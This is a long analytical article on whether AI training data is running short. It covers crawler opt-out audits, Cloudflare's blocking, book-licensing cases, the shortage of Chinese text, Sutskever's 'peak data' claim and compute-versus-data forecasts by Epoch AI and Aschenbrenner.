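By August the idea that AI would hit a data wall was common enough that Time published a rebuttal. Ferguson and Levin (2024) argued in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* that only cheap data was running out. They expected AI companies to turn to more expensive data, as oil producers began to extract oil that had been too expensive before prices rose after 1973. They cited estimates that search engines can't reach 96% to 99.8% of online data, and noted that major archives have digitised only about a tenth of their holdings.

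The argument about incentives is sound, and Villalobos and colleagues made much the same one. But demand growing 2.4-fold a year would use up even these reserves quickly. If 96% of online data is hidden from search engines, the total is 25 times what they can reach, enough for another 3.7 years. If 99.8% is hidden, the total is 500 times what they can reach, enough for about seven. Much of the hidden data isn't text, and most of it has owners who can refuse to sell.

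## Websites that shut out crawlers, and the shortage of Chinese text

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast counted useful public text whether or not its owners wanted AI companies to have it. The next month, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer auditors, warned that owners were quickly closing their sites to AI. Its paper, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), predicted that much of the open web would become off limits to academics as well as companies. Text that AI developers were allowed to use could then run short even though plenty of text still existed. Chinese officials and companies have since begun to worry about a related shortage, because very little of the open web is in Chinese.

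### How site owners refuse crawlers

A crawler is a program that copies web pages automatically. Before copying a site, a cooperative crawler reads a file called robots.txt, in which the owner lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should not copy. The convention dates from 1994, when owners mainly wanted to stop crawlers from disrupting their sites. An owner who doesn't want to help train ChatGPT can now use it to turn away GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, also follows the file.

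But robots.txt is only a request, and the server will still send the page to a crawler that ignores it. To block a crawler, the owner has to make the server refuse it, which often works only if the crawler gives its real name. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for robots.txt, cites a case from August 2025 in which the AI search company Perplexity fetched pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler. According to the internet company Cloudflare, Perplexity used undeclared crawlers that kept switching networks.

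Website owners can also forbid crawling or AI training in their terms of service. These terms can set more specific conditions than robots.txt, such as allowing research but not commercial use, and a court might enforce them. But they are written for people, and most crawlers ignore them.

### What the auditors measured

Longpre and colleagues started from three public training datasets built from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 sites that contributed the most tokens to each, which came to 3,950 sites after removing duplicates. They added 10,000 sites drawn at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three datasets. For every site, they looked up old versions of robots.txt and the terms of service in the Internet Archive, month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

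They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one of seven organisations from the whole site. Five were AI developers (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta), and the other two were Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

| Share of tokens restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text in the three datasets | about 1% | 5% to 7% |
| Text from the largest sites | under 3% | 20% to 33% |
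| News text from the largest sites | 3% | nearly 45% |

The sharp rise in blocking began after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that website owners could block its crawler, GPTBot. Restrictions in terms of service grew more slowly but covered far more text, between 45% and 55% of all tokens.

404 Media's *The backlash against AI scraping is real and measurable* reported that about 5% of the 14,000 websites had blocked AI crawlers, but the 5% is a share of the text, not of the websites. The figure also overstates the loss for most individual developers, because a site counts as restricted even if it bars only one crawler. Among C4's largest sites, OpenAI was barred from 25.9% of the text, Anthropic from 13.3%, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta from 4.1%. Some of this variation was accidental, as Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites had barred crawler names that Anthropic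 doesn't recognise but not the crawler it uses.

The auditors also measured what a developer would lose if it collected the same text again. The restrictions did not affect existing copies. C4 dates from April 2019, years before the first site blocked GPTBot, and anyone can still download it. The restrictions therefore mostly affect new text and companies that start collecting late.

Website restrictions have little effect on the date of a shortage. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, losing 7% of the whole stock of text would bring the date forward by about a month, and losing a third, by less than six months. Even if developers obeyed every restriction in the terms of service, the shortage would come only 8 to 11 months earlier.

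### How far the refusals have spread

Longpre and colleagues predicted that robots.txt would restrict another 2% to 4% of the text in the three datasets by April 2025, for a total of 7% to 11%. A separate test suggests they were about right. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues took a different web dataset, FineWeb-Edu, and removed every page whose site barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which eliminated 8% of the tokens.

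Later audits show that news organisations and popular sites often refuse crawlers, while other sites rarely do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that spread misinformation. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million most visited websites. The newest, *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), covers 3.4 million sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains.

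| Audit | Date | Sites | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | Reputable news | nearly 60% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | Misinformation | under 10% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top thousand | 25% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million | 11% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | Five European domains | 0.7% to 3.8% |

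The studies use different definitions: the first audit counts sites that bar any AI crawler, the second counts only those that bar GPTBot, and Lawenda includes other machine-readable signals. The European figures are somewhat too low because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which can't collect pages from sites that block it. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.3% of sites refused.

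In the European Union these requests have legal force. Developers may mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right in a machine-readable way, and the AI Act requires them to respect that reservation. But often the owner didn't make the choice. Lawenda traced 78% of Czech refusals to companies that build or host websites and set the refusal by default. Owners keep these defaults on 60% to 95% of a company's sites, but at most 2.1% of owners turn on a refusal when they have to do it themselves. A few companies could therefore close or reopen much of a country's web to crawlers by changing a default setting.

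### What a model loses

Fan and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the full dataset and one without the sites that had opted out. Average accuracy on ten general tests was 42.5% with the full dataset and 42.8% without those sites, so respecting the opt-outs did not measurably reduce accuracy. They then removed another 1,158 news publishers, a further 4% of the text, and accuracy was 42.6%.

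Copying explains part of this. Even after Fan and colleagues removed the New York Times website, 0.27% of documents still shared a run of 50 tokens with its articles, compared with 0.35% before, because other sites had republished the material. However, the models without the restricted text did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims designed to fool them. Adding restricted medical pages late in training also helped noticeably.

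Each of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, whether or not the dataset included the restricted sites. The experiment therefore tests whether the missing text was unusually valuable, and for general knowledge it wasn't. It can't show what happens to a developer who has already used everything else and needs the missing 8% just to have more text.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for a decline in the quality of web text. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu is selected, the share of tokens from news outlets rated highly for accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. But the share of text that a model rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

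### From requests to barriers and prices

Because Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, it can block crawlers that a website could otherwise only ask to stay away. According to Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026), more than 20% of web domains use its network. In September 2025, Cloudflare (2025) reported that 3.8 million domains were using its ready-made robots.txt to refuse training. Constantin's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Cloudflare announced that, from 15 September 2026, it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements.

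The plan ran into trouble with crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI training, because few site owners want to disappear from Google. That September, Cloudflare dropped its planned block on Google's crawler (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). Instead, it now writes a rule against training into robots.txt, which again leaves the biggest search companies free to decide whether to comply. Google and Apple honour such rules, and Microsoft's Bing plans to do so from early 2027 (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*). Cloudflare still blocks crawlers that serve both purposes if their operators don't disclose enough about how they use the pages (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*).

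About 17% of sites that use Cloudflare disallow AI training on their content, which would be roughly 3% of all web domains. These restrictions reduce the supply of new text for companies that respect them, especially text from sites that depend on advertising.

Cloudflare has also tried to set up a market, at first by letting publishers charge for each visit by a crawler. It is now moving to payment for each use because a company can use an article a thousand times after a crawler has copied it once, as TechCentral.ie points out in *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026). It has also opened a waiting list for a service that would let owners charge for any page or dataset (Lohe, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, 2026). A fee per visit puts a price on training text, but payment for each use should make little difference to pretraining because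 it mainly concerns pages that a chatbot consults while answering a question.

Licensing deals make text more expensive for the company that signs them and can reduce the supply for others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of its rivals. They attributed this to licensing agreements. Developers without a deal have to negotiate one or do without the text.

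### Books

American courts have so far mostly affected how much AI companies pay for books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, so it needed no permission. The ruling also covered printed books that the company had bought and scanned. It did not cover the pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded to build a library, and in September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claim over those copies, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

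At 90,000 words each, those books contain about 56 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what Meta used for Llama 3. A trillion tokens of books would cost about $27 billion at the settlement rate. Buying the books at $20 a copy, which the ruling left open as a legal route, would cost under $200 million, plus the cost of scanning.

Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors suing the company had argued their case badly. He thought training on books without permission would often be illegal, because huge numbers of machine-written books could ruin the market for the originals. If higher courts agree with him, developers might need a licence for every book, and some authors would refuse.

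### Stack Overflow and the text nobody writes

Even without blocking or licensing, a source of text can shrink because people stop writing for it. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, but fewer than 50,000 two years after ChatGPT came out, about as many as in 2009. These figures come from *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026) ("AI is eating up the internet, and we're running out of things to feed it"), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The article dates the whole fall to after ChatGPT's release, but the peak came eight years earlier, so some of the fall probably had other causes.

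The same article describes an unnamed study that followed 24,304 active contributors for 17 months after the release. The most skilled and respected were the most likely to leave, and losing experts matters more for training than losing beginners' questions. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9% to 25.7%, and contributions fell by about 35%. Without a comparison group, such figures can't separate the effect of chatbots from a decline already under way.

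If each question and its answers total 1,000 tokens, a drop of 150,000 questions a month removes less than 2 billion tokens a year, about a hundredth of a percent of Llama 3's training data. The more important loss is public answers about newer software, which the old answers don't cover. People still have questions about this software, but they now take many of them to chatbots, where only the company running the chatbot can see the conversation.

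### Chinese as a scarce language

Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese, according to the tracking company W3Techs. Stan (2026) cites these figures in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* and reports that Chinese experts think the shortage of Chinese text could hold the country back as much as American limits on chip exports.

The figure is a poor measure of how much Chinese text exists, because W3Techs counts websites, and a personal blog counts as much as an encyclopedia. Japanese has about a tenth as many speakers as Chinese but almost four times the share. Japanese people are unlikely to write forty times as much each, so a better explanation is that Chinese people do much of their writing inside apps. WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share their data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers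 have begun to ban AI training too. So here too, the text probably exists but most developers can't get it, which would give the owners of the big apps an advantage.

The Chinese government treats the shortage as a strategic problem. In June 2026 the National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture and robotics. In October the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called high-quality data the "hard currency" of AI in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The contest between large models enters its second half") (姚, 2026). The plan should help developers build specialised tools, but factory records and medical data cannot replace trillions of tokens of ordinary Chinese prose.

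Chinese developers can also train on English, and some evidence suggests that knowledge carries over between languages. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it tested the model on machine translations of the MMLU exam questions. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 80.1% in Mandarin, which was higher than its predecessor's English score. It scored 80.9% in Latvian, a language with fewer than two million speakers and far less text than Chinese. But the transfer is uneven, as GPT-4 scored only 62.0% in Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers.

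Opt-outs may also make other languages relatively more useful. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open Swiss model, reports that the model's developers lost more tokens in English than in all other languages combined when they removed text from sites that had later blocked AI crawlers. A Chinese developer can therefore get most general knowledge from foreign text, but it still depends on Chinese writers and the companies that hold their text for Chinese law, local news and current slang.

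## Ilya Sutskever's "peak data" and the industry's warnings

Unlike the forecasters and auditors behind the earlier warnings, Ilya Sutskever had worked inside one of the biggest AI companies. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist while it built GPT-3 and GPT-4, and he had done as much as anyone to persuade the field that bigger models trained on more text would keep improving. In December 2024, seven months after leaving OpenAI, he told an audience of researchers that this approach would end because there is only one internet.

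### What Sutskever said in Vancouver

Sutskever was at NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest AI research conferences, to collect a prize for a paper from a decade earlier. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, named the paper, which he had written with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. In 2014 the three had trained a neural network to translate, and they claimed on their closing slide that a very big network with a very big dataset was sure to succeed. In his 2024 talk, Sutskever told the audience that the supply of data could not keep up.

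*Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* ("Ilya's latest talk at NeurIPS 2024"), a transcript based on the recording's captions, gives Sutskever's full argument. He said that compute keeps growing because chips, algorithms and clusters all improve, but "the data is not growing because we have but one internet", so "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He called data the fossil fuel of AI, which had somehow been created and was now being used by developers. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more", he said, but added that the existing data would still take the field quite far.

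Some press reports give Sutskever a stronger claim than the one in the recording. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him as saying "now we've run out" and leaves out his remark about how far the existing data would go. The difference matters because reaching a peak doesn't mean running out; oil production peaks while a lot of oil is still in the ground. A second transcript, CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, has "hit" instead of "achieved" but otherwise matches the first.

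Sutskever didn't estimate how much text exists or say when pretraining would end. His claim that data is not growing roughly agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that text on the web grows very slowly compared with compute.

He was just as vague about what would come next, and said so. He listed three ideas that others were already discussing: agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own; synthetic data, though he said that working out what this meant was a big challenge; and inference-time compute, meaning that a model does more computation before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released that September, was the best-known example of the third.

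Then he showed a chart of mammals' brain and body mass. In most species, brain mass rises with body mass along one line, but humans' closest extinct relatives, such as Neanderthals, follow a line with a different slope. He took this as a biological precedent for a second way to scale, and described pretraining as only the first thing AI researchers had worked out how to scale. The chart makes it more plausible that another way exists, but gives no indication of how soon anyone will find it.

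In the longer run, Sutskever expected systems that act independently, reason, understand things from limited data and are aware of themselves. If he is right that they will need only limited data, the shortage he described would stop mattering. He was therefore predicting the end of one training method, and was if anything more confident than most that progress would continue.

He also warned that "the more it reasons the more unpredictable it becomes". Until then, he explained, deep learning had mostly copied human intuition, the processing people do in about a tenth of a second, and its results were easy to anticipate. Reasoning is less predictable, and he pointed out that the best chess programs surprise even the best human players. But a grandmaster who can't foresee a program's next move can still confidently predict that it will win, because its goal is known, whereas the goal of a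 general system may be much less clear.

### The disappointing models of late 2024

Sutskever spoke a month after several news outlets had reported trouble at the largest laboratories. The first report was Palazzolo's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, an article in The Information about Orion, OpenAI's next big model. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI employees told The Information that Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than GPT-4's over GPT-3, and that it wasn't reliably better at coding. The article cited a dwindling supply of good text as a major reason.

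Bloomberg followed with a story that NDTV also carried. Three people told its reporters that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's hopes, and Anthropic had delayed its large model, Claude 3.5 Opus. Two people blamed the weak coding of OpenAI's Orion partly on a lack of code to train on. OpenAI had also tried synthetic data, but employees quoted in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, complained that it made Orion too similar to earlier models.

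These accounts came from people close to the training runs, but they were anonymous and relayed by reporters. They are better evidence of disappointment than of its cause. In the Reuters story *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) mention several other problems: hardware fails during long runs, power is short, and researchers may not learn how good a model is until months of training are over. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* treats the lack of data as one theory among several.

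Smaller gains can also be what the scaling laws predict. Orion became GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wrote at the time that each half-step in the version number had meant about ten times more pretraining compute. By that rule, OpenAI increased compute a hundredfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but only tenfold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Under the 2020 scaling laws, loss falls by about 21% with a hundredfold increase and 11% with a tenfold one, even with unlimited text. Vinyals, by then a leader of Google's Gemini project, made a related point that autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*: each further improvement takes exponentially more effort. This was also true when text was plentiful.

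Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* points out that executives stayed optimistic in public. That November, Altman wrote on X that "there is no wall".

### What OpenAI said about GPT-4.5

Five months later, in April 2025, OpenAI released a recorded conversation between Altman and three people who had built GPT-4.5. One of them, Alex Paino, said that compute had been the main constraint up to about GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 the team was in some respects limited by data. His colleague Daniel Selsam expected data to become the bottleneck wherever compute grew faster than data, and thought the solution was algorithms that learn more from the same text.

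This is the best first-hand evidence from the period, because the speakers gave their names and were describing a training run they had carried out themselves. The arithmetic makes their account plausible. If GPT-4 took around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5 took ten times as much, GPT-4.5 would need about 41 trillion tokens under the square-root rule. Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens, of which perhaps a fifth, or 26 trillion, is good enough to use. A developer could reach 41 trillion by training on some of that text twice or finding more elsewhere, so GPT-4.5 could be short of fresh text years before a run used up the whole public web.

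The complaint was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Paino was referring to some aspects of the data, and Bloomberg's sources had been referring to code. A laboratory can have a large surplus of general prose and still lack good examples of the skill it is trying to improve.

### Two claims that the text had already gone

Elon Musk went much further in January 2025, in a conversation with the advertising executive Mark Penn streamed on X. He said that AI companies had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" for training the year before. Musk runs xAI, so he could know how much text one company had found, but his claim covered AI companies in general and he gave no figures for it. Llama 3's training text was only about a seventh of the distinct usable text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the indexed web, and that estimate leaves out private messages and undigitised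 archives. Musk may have been making the much weaker claim that developers had by then copied most of the text that was easy to copy. He expected synthetic data to fill the gap, with models grading their own work, though he admitted that it would be hard to tell a real answer from an invented one.

Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of the bank Goldman Sachs, said on the bank's podcast in October 2025 that "we've already run out of data", by which he evidently meant the public web. He doesn't train frontier models, and he based the claim partly on a guess that the Chinese company DeepSeek had kept its costs low by training on the output of existing models. Even if the guess is right, a company may train on another model's output because it is cheap, whether or not human text is scarce. Raphael did not expect the shortage to be a serious constraint, because businesses hold large amounts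 of data that nobody has trained on.

### How far text resembles oil

Sutskever's comparison with fossil fuel stuck, though it only partly fits.

| | Oil | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of use | Burning destroys it | Training leaves it intact |
| Rival users | Each barrel goes to one buyer | Any number of developers can train on the same page |
| New supply | Takes millions of years to form | People write more every day |
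| Using it again | Impossible | Possible, but each reading teaches less |
| Cost of getting more | Rises once the easy deposits are gone | Rises once the free web pages are gone |

The Decoder suggests that Sutskever was probably thinking of the knowledge a model can extract from text, which doesn't increase when someone duplicates a file. A second company can use a copy to train the same model, but training a better one requires new text or getting more out of the text already used. Training on the same text repeatedly brings limited gains, as Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 forecast.

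"There'll be no more" is wrong if taken literally, because people keep writing, even if the searchable web hardly grows. The word "peak" is also misleading. Oil production peaks and then declines, but the stock of text should not shrink, except through deletions and owners closing their sites. Particular sources can peak, as Stack Overflow's questions did in 2014, but "plateau" would be more accurate for text as a whole.

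The consequences of a shortage differ too. A country without oil has to stop its engines, whereas a developer without new text can still train every model it could train before, and any improvement in method also works on the old text.

The comparison holds up better for cost. Like oil, the web built up over a long time before anyone thought of its later use, and developers got the first and best part almost free. Each addition after that costs more. The history of oil should also make people cautious about announcing peaks. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak by about 1970. It did, and then fell for decades, but it passed the old record in 2018 because companies had learned to extract oil from shale. Hubbert's forecast held only for the deposits and methods he knew, and a forecast based on free public text has the same weakness. Ferguson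 and Levin had already used oil to argue that higher prices would bring out more data.

### A call to build the next internet

Will DePue, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI that is nearly used up in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026). He wants a data-gathering effort on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre programme. He would begin with a census of existing data, then predict what models will still be bad at in 2030 and work backwards to what developers should collect now. Companies could license private archives, buy whole firms for their records, persuade others to stop deleting their records, and pay experts to write new material.

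He puts the supply of useful public text at about 300 trillion tokens. This matches Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock, which counts repeated training on the same text, so fresh text is scarcer than he suggests. He also reports that developers spend roughly $7 billion a year with data vendors and expects this to exceed $100 billion by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year.

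Even $100 billion would not pay for as much new text as the web already holds. At $50 an hour, it would buy 2 billion hours of expert work. If the experts typed 40 words a minute without a pause, they would produce about 6 trillion tokens, less than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3. DePue mostly has in mind hard tasks for reinforcement learning and records of how people do their jobs, and the spending makes more sense for those. Much of that knowledge has never been on the web. The shortage he describes therefore differs from Sutskever's, because it would exist even if the web were ten times larger.

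As evidence, he points out that models do worst in fields where the web has little material, and he attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to deliberate data collection. He thinks models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as at programming if they had the same data. That may be so, but programming and mathematics also have answers that a program can check, and his examples can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of checkable answers. He accepts that someone might find a method that needs far less data, but thinks such discoveries are too unpredictable to plan around. One reader objected that businesses would be foolish to sell the knowledge that sets them apart, and would do better with models that learn on the job and keep what they learn inside the company.

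### The AI100 panel

In November 2026, the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) raised the same worry. Stanford University runs AI100, which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, gives as the report's first main conclusion that scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference-time compute.

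Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and thinks compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the twelve-member panel, which includes Peter Norvig, one of the three Google researchers who urged everyone in 2009 to gather data.

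The conclusion gives no figures, so it rests on the panel's expertise. It also covers two constraints, the cost of training and the supply of text. If training a larger model costs too much, a company may stop enlarging its models while it still has text to spare, and an observer would see the same slowdown as if the text had run out.

### Who stood to gain

Sutskever had a reason to want pretraining to be near its end. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised over $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, and he told Hu and Tong that it was working on an alternative to scaling up pretraining, without saying what. A small laboratory can't outspend Google on pretraining, so it needs investors to believe in something else. By April 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence at about $32 billion. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described the company as "squarely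 an age of research company". Sara Hooker, a member of the AI100 panel, had likewise co-founded a start-up, Adaption Labs, to pursue an alternative to ever larger models.

Firms that sell data gain from the opposite remedy. DePue expects them to prosper until AI no longer needs data, and thinks most other businesses will also be in trouble by then. One of them, Mercor, is rumoured to have $2 billion in revenue three years after its founding. Nvidia, which sells the chips, could benefit from either remedy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an Indian conference in October 2024 that inference followed its own scaling law and had increased demand.

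None of this makes the warnings false. Sutskever may have started his company because he had already concluded that pretraining would run short of data, in which case he held the belief before he had a commercial interest in it. The people who denied any problem had interests too, since the high valuations of the largest AI companies depended partly on the promise that scaling would continue. That is a reason to give extra weight to the GPT-4.5 team, who said that compute was no longer their only limit while their employer was raising money for ever larger computing centres.

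## What a data limit meant to people worried about advanced AI

People who feared what advanced AI might do cared about a shortage of text because it could change how long the world had to prepare. Many of their forecasts extend the growth of training compute until models reach some crucial level of ability, much as Finnveden's 2020 post did. These forecasts assume that developers can keep turning extra compute into better models. If text runs short first, models reach that level later than forecast, or developers have to get there with some other kind of training.

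### Amodei's one-in-ten chance

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the Hard Fork podcast that there was "maybe a 10% chance" that an inability to gather enough data would interrupt scaling (Henshall, 2023, *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*). The estimate was much cited, and Villalobos and colleagues later gave it as a reason to study the question. That same month, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI could give many people dangerous know-how, especially in biology.

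Amodei gave no calculation and no end date, so nobody can say whether he was right. His guess was in the same range as the 20% chance of a serious slowdown by 2040 that Epoch AI's team had estimated in 2022, also by judgement.

Amodei said a little more in August, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He said that on a naive view, developers were not far from running out of data, but that there were many other sources and many ways to generate more, which he declined to describe. He guessed that data would not be a blocker, then added, "Maybe it would be better if it was, but it won't be." He didn't explain the remark, but in an interview that also covered bioterrorism and cyberattacks, it sounds like a wish for more time.

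Others close to the question were just as calm. Sutskever said in March 2023 that the data situation was "still quite good", 21 months before he announced peak data. Jaime Sevilla gave Henshall much the same reasons for optimism as Epoch AI's 2022 paper. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* described a "soft consensus" at Epoch AI that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than compute, but admitted that this was based more on intuition than on rigorous research.

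In July 2025 Amodei gave a 20% or 25% chance that models would stop improving within the next two years, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. His forecast was about models, not data, so it doesn't show that he had become more worried about running out of text. In February 2026 he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

### Aschenbrenner's data wall

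Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought models might be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He based this on steady growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, each roughly tripling every year, plus gains from teaching models to reason and use tools. In one of the essays, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that the data wall might break this trend.

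He noted that Common Crawl holds more than 100 trillion tokens, of which about 30 trillion remain after fairly simple removal of duplicates. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so he concluded that it was already using "basically all the data". This is an exaggeration, because 15 trillion is only half of what remains and Common Crawl covers only part of the web. He also pointed out that public code on GitHub came to only a few trillion tokens, and that repeating text stops helping after about 16 passes. He expected progress to level off without a new method, however much companies spent.

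He still guessed that they would find one. He argued that a model skims a mathematics textbook during pretraining, while a student reads two pages, thinks about them, talks to friends, tries a problem, fails and tries again until the idea makes sense. Synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning were, in his view, all attempts to let models study as the student does. His precedent was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated human experts and then played millions of games against itself until it was better than any of them.

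The weak point of the comparison is that Go has a clear winner, so a program can score millions of games without human help. No program can reliably score a legal opinion or a plan for a company.

Aschenbrenner thought that getting past the data wall could make AI progress faster than it had been before. Most of the web is junk, so most training compute is used on junk, and a model trained with the same compute on excellent material might be far better. He therefore thought the data wall made the pace of progress more uncertain, since progress might stall, leaving language models about as important as the internet, or it might speed up.

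He also expected the shortage to affect competition. While laboratories published their methods, everyone used similar ones. If the solution to the shortage was secret, one company could advance while its rivals stalled, and open-source developers would find it much harder to keep up. He thought the winning method would be one of the most valuable secrets the United States had. Secrecy would make it harder to prepare for advanced AI even if average progress were no faster, because outsiders would be less able to tell how close the leading company was.

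### Data compared with power, chips and latency

Two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Epoch AI published a study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Growth at that rate would lead to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

| Limit | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
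|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because a model processes text in batches, one after another. Each batch takes a minimum amount of time, which grows with the size of the model, so a training run of several months has time for only a limited number of them.

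Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that electricity would be the first limit on larger runs, followed by chips. If so, a shortage of data would hardly change when powerful AI arrives, because a shortage of electricity would slow developers first.

But that ranking depends on what counts as data. By the square-root rule, such a run needs

√(20/6 × 2 × 10²⁹) ≈ 8.2 × 10¹⁴, or about 820 trillion tokens

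The study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, before removing low-quality text. It expected developers using text alone to run out of data in about five years. It therefore added about ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these add about 440 trillion tokens. That would nearly double the supply, although the study's summary suggests that images and video could triple it.

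The upper end of the range is more doubtful. To illustrate how the supply could reach 20 quadrillion tokens, Epoch AI started with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. It assumed that this total would double by 2030 and that developers would discard 80%, leaving 2.4 quadrillion. Training on that data ten times brings the total to 24 quadrillion, or roughly 20. Nine tenths of the figure is therefore repeated data, with the tenth pass counted as much as the first. In a forecast published earlier that summer, Epoch AI had assumed that repetition could multiply the supply by at most five.

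The range leaves out synthetic data, which might have removed the limit. Epoch AI estimated that a model could write all the training text for a successor with ten times its training compute, and that this would only double the total compute needed. Under the Chinchilla rule, the successor would have √10 times as many parameters and need √10 times as much text. The older model uses two operations per parameter to write each token. Epoch AI assumed that reasoning step by step would multiply the number of operations by ten but raise the quality of the text to the successor's level.

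Writing the text: 2 × 10 × N × √10 D ≈ 63 ND

Training the successor: 6 × √10 N × √10 D = 60 ND

The two costs are almost equal. The study called this very speculative, because nobody had yet shown that the method worked in pretraining at the largest scale.

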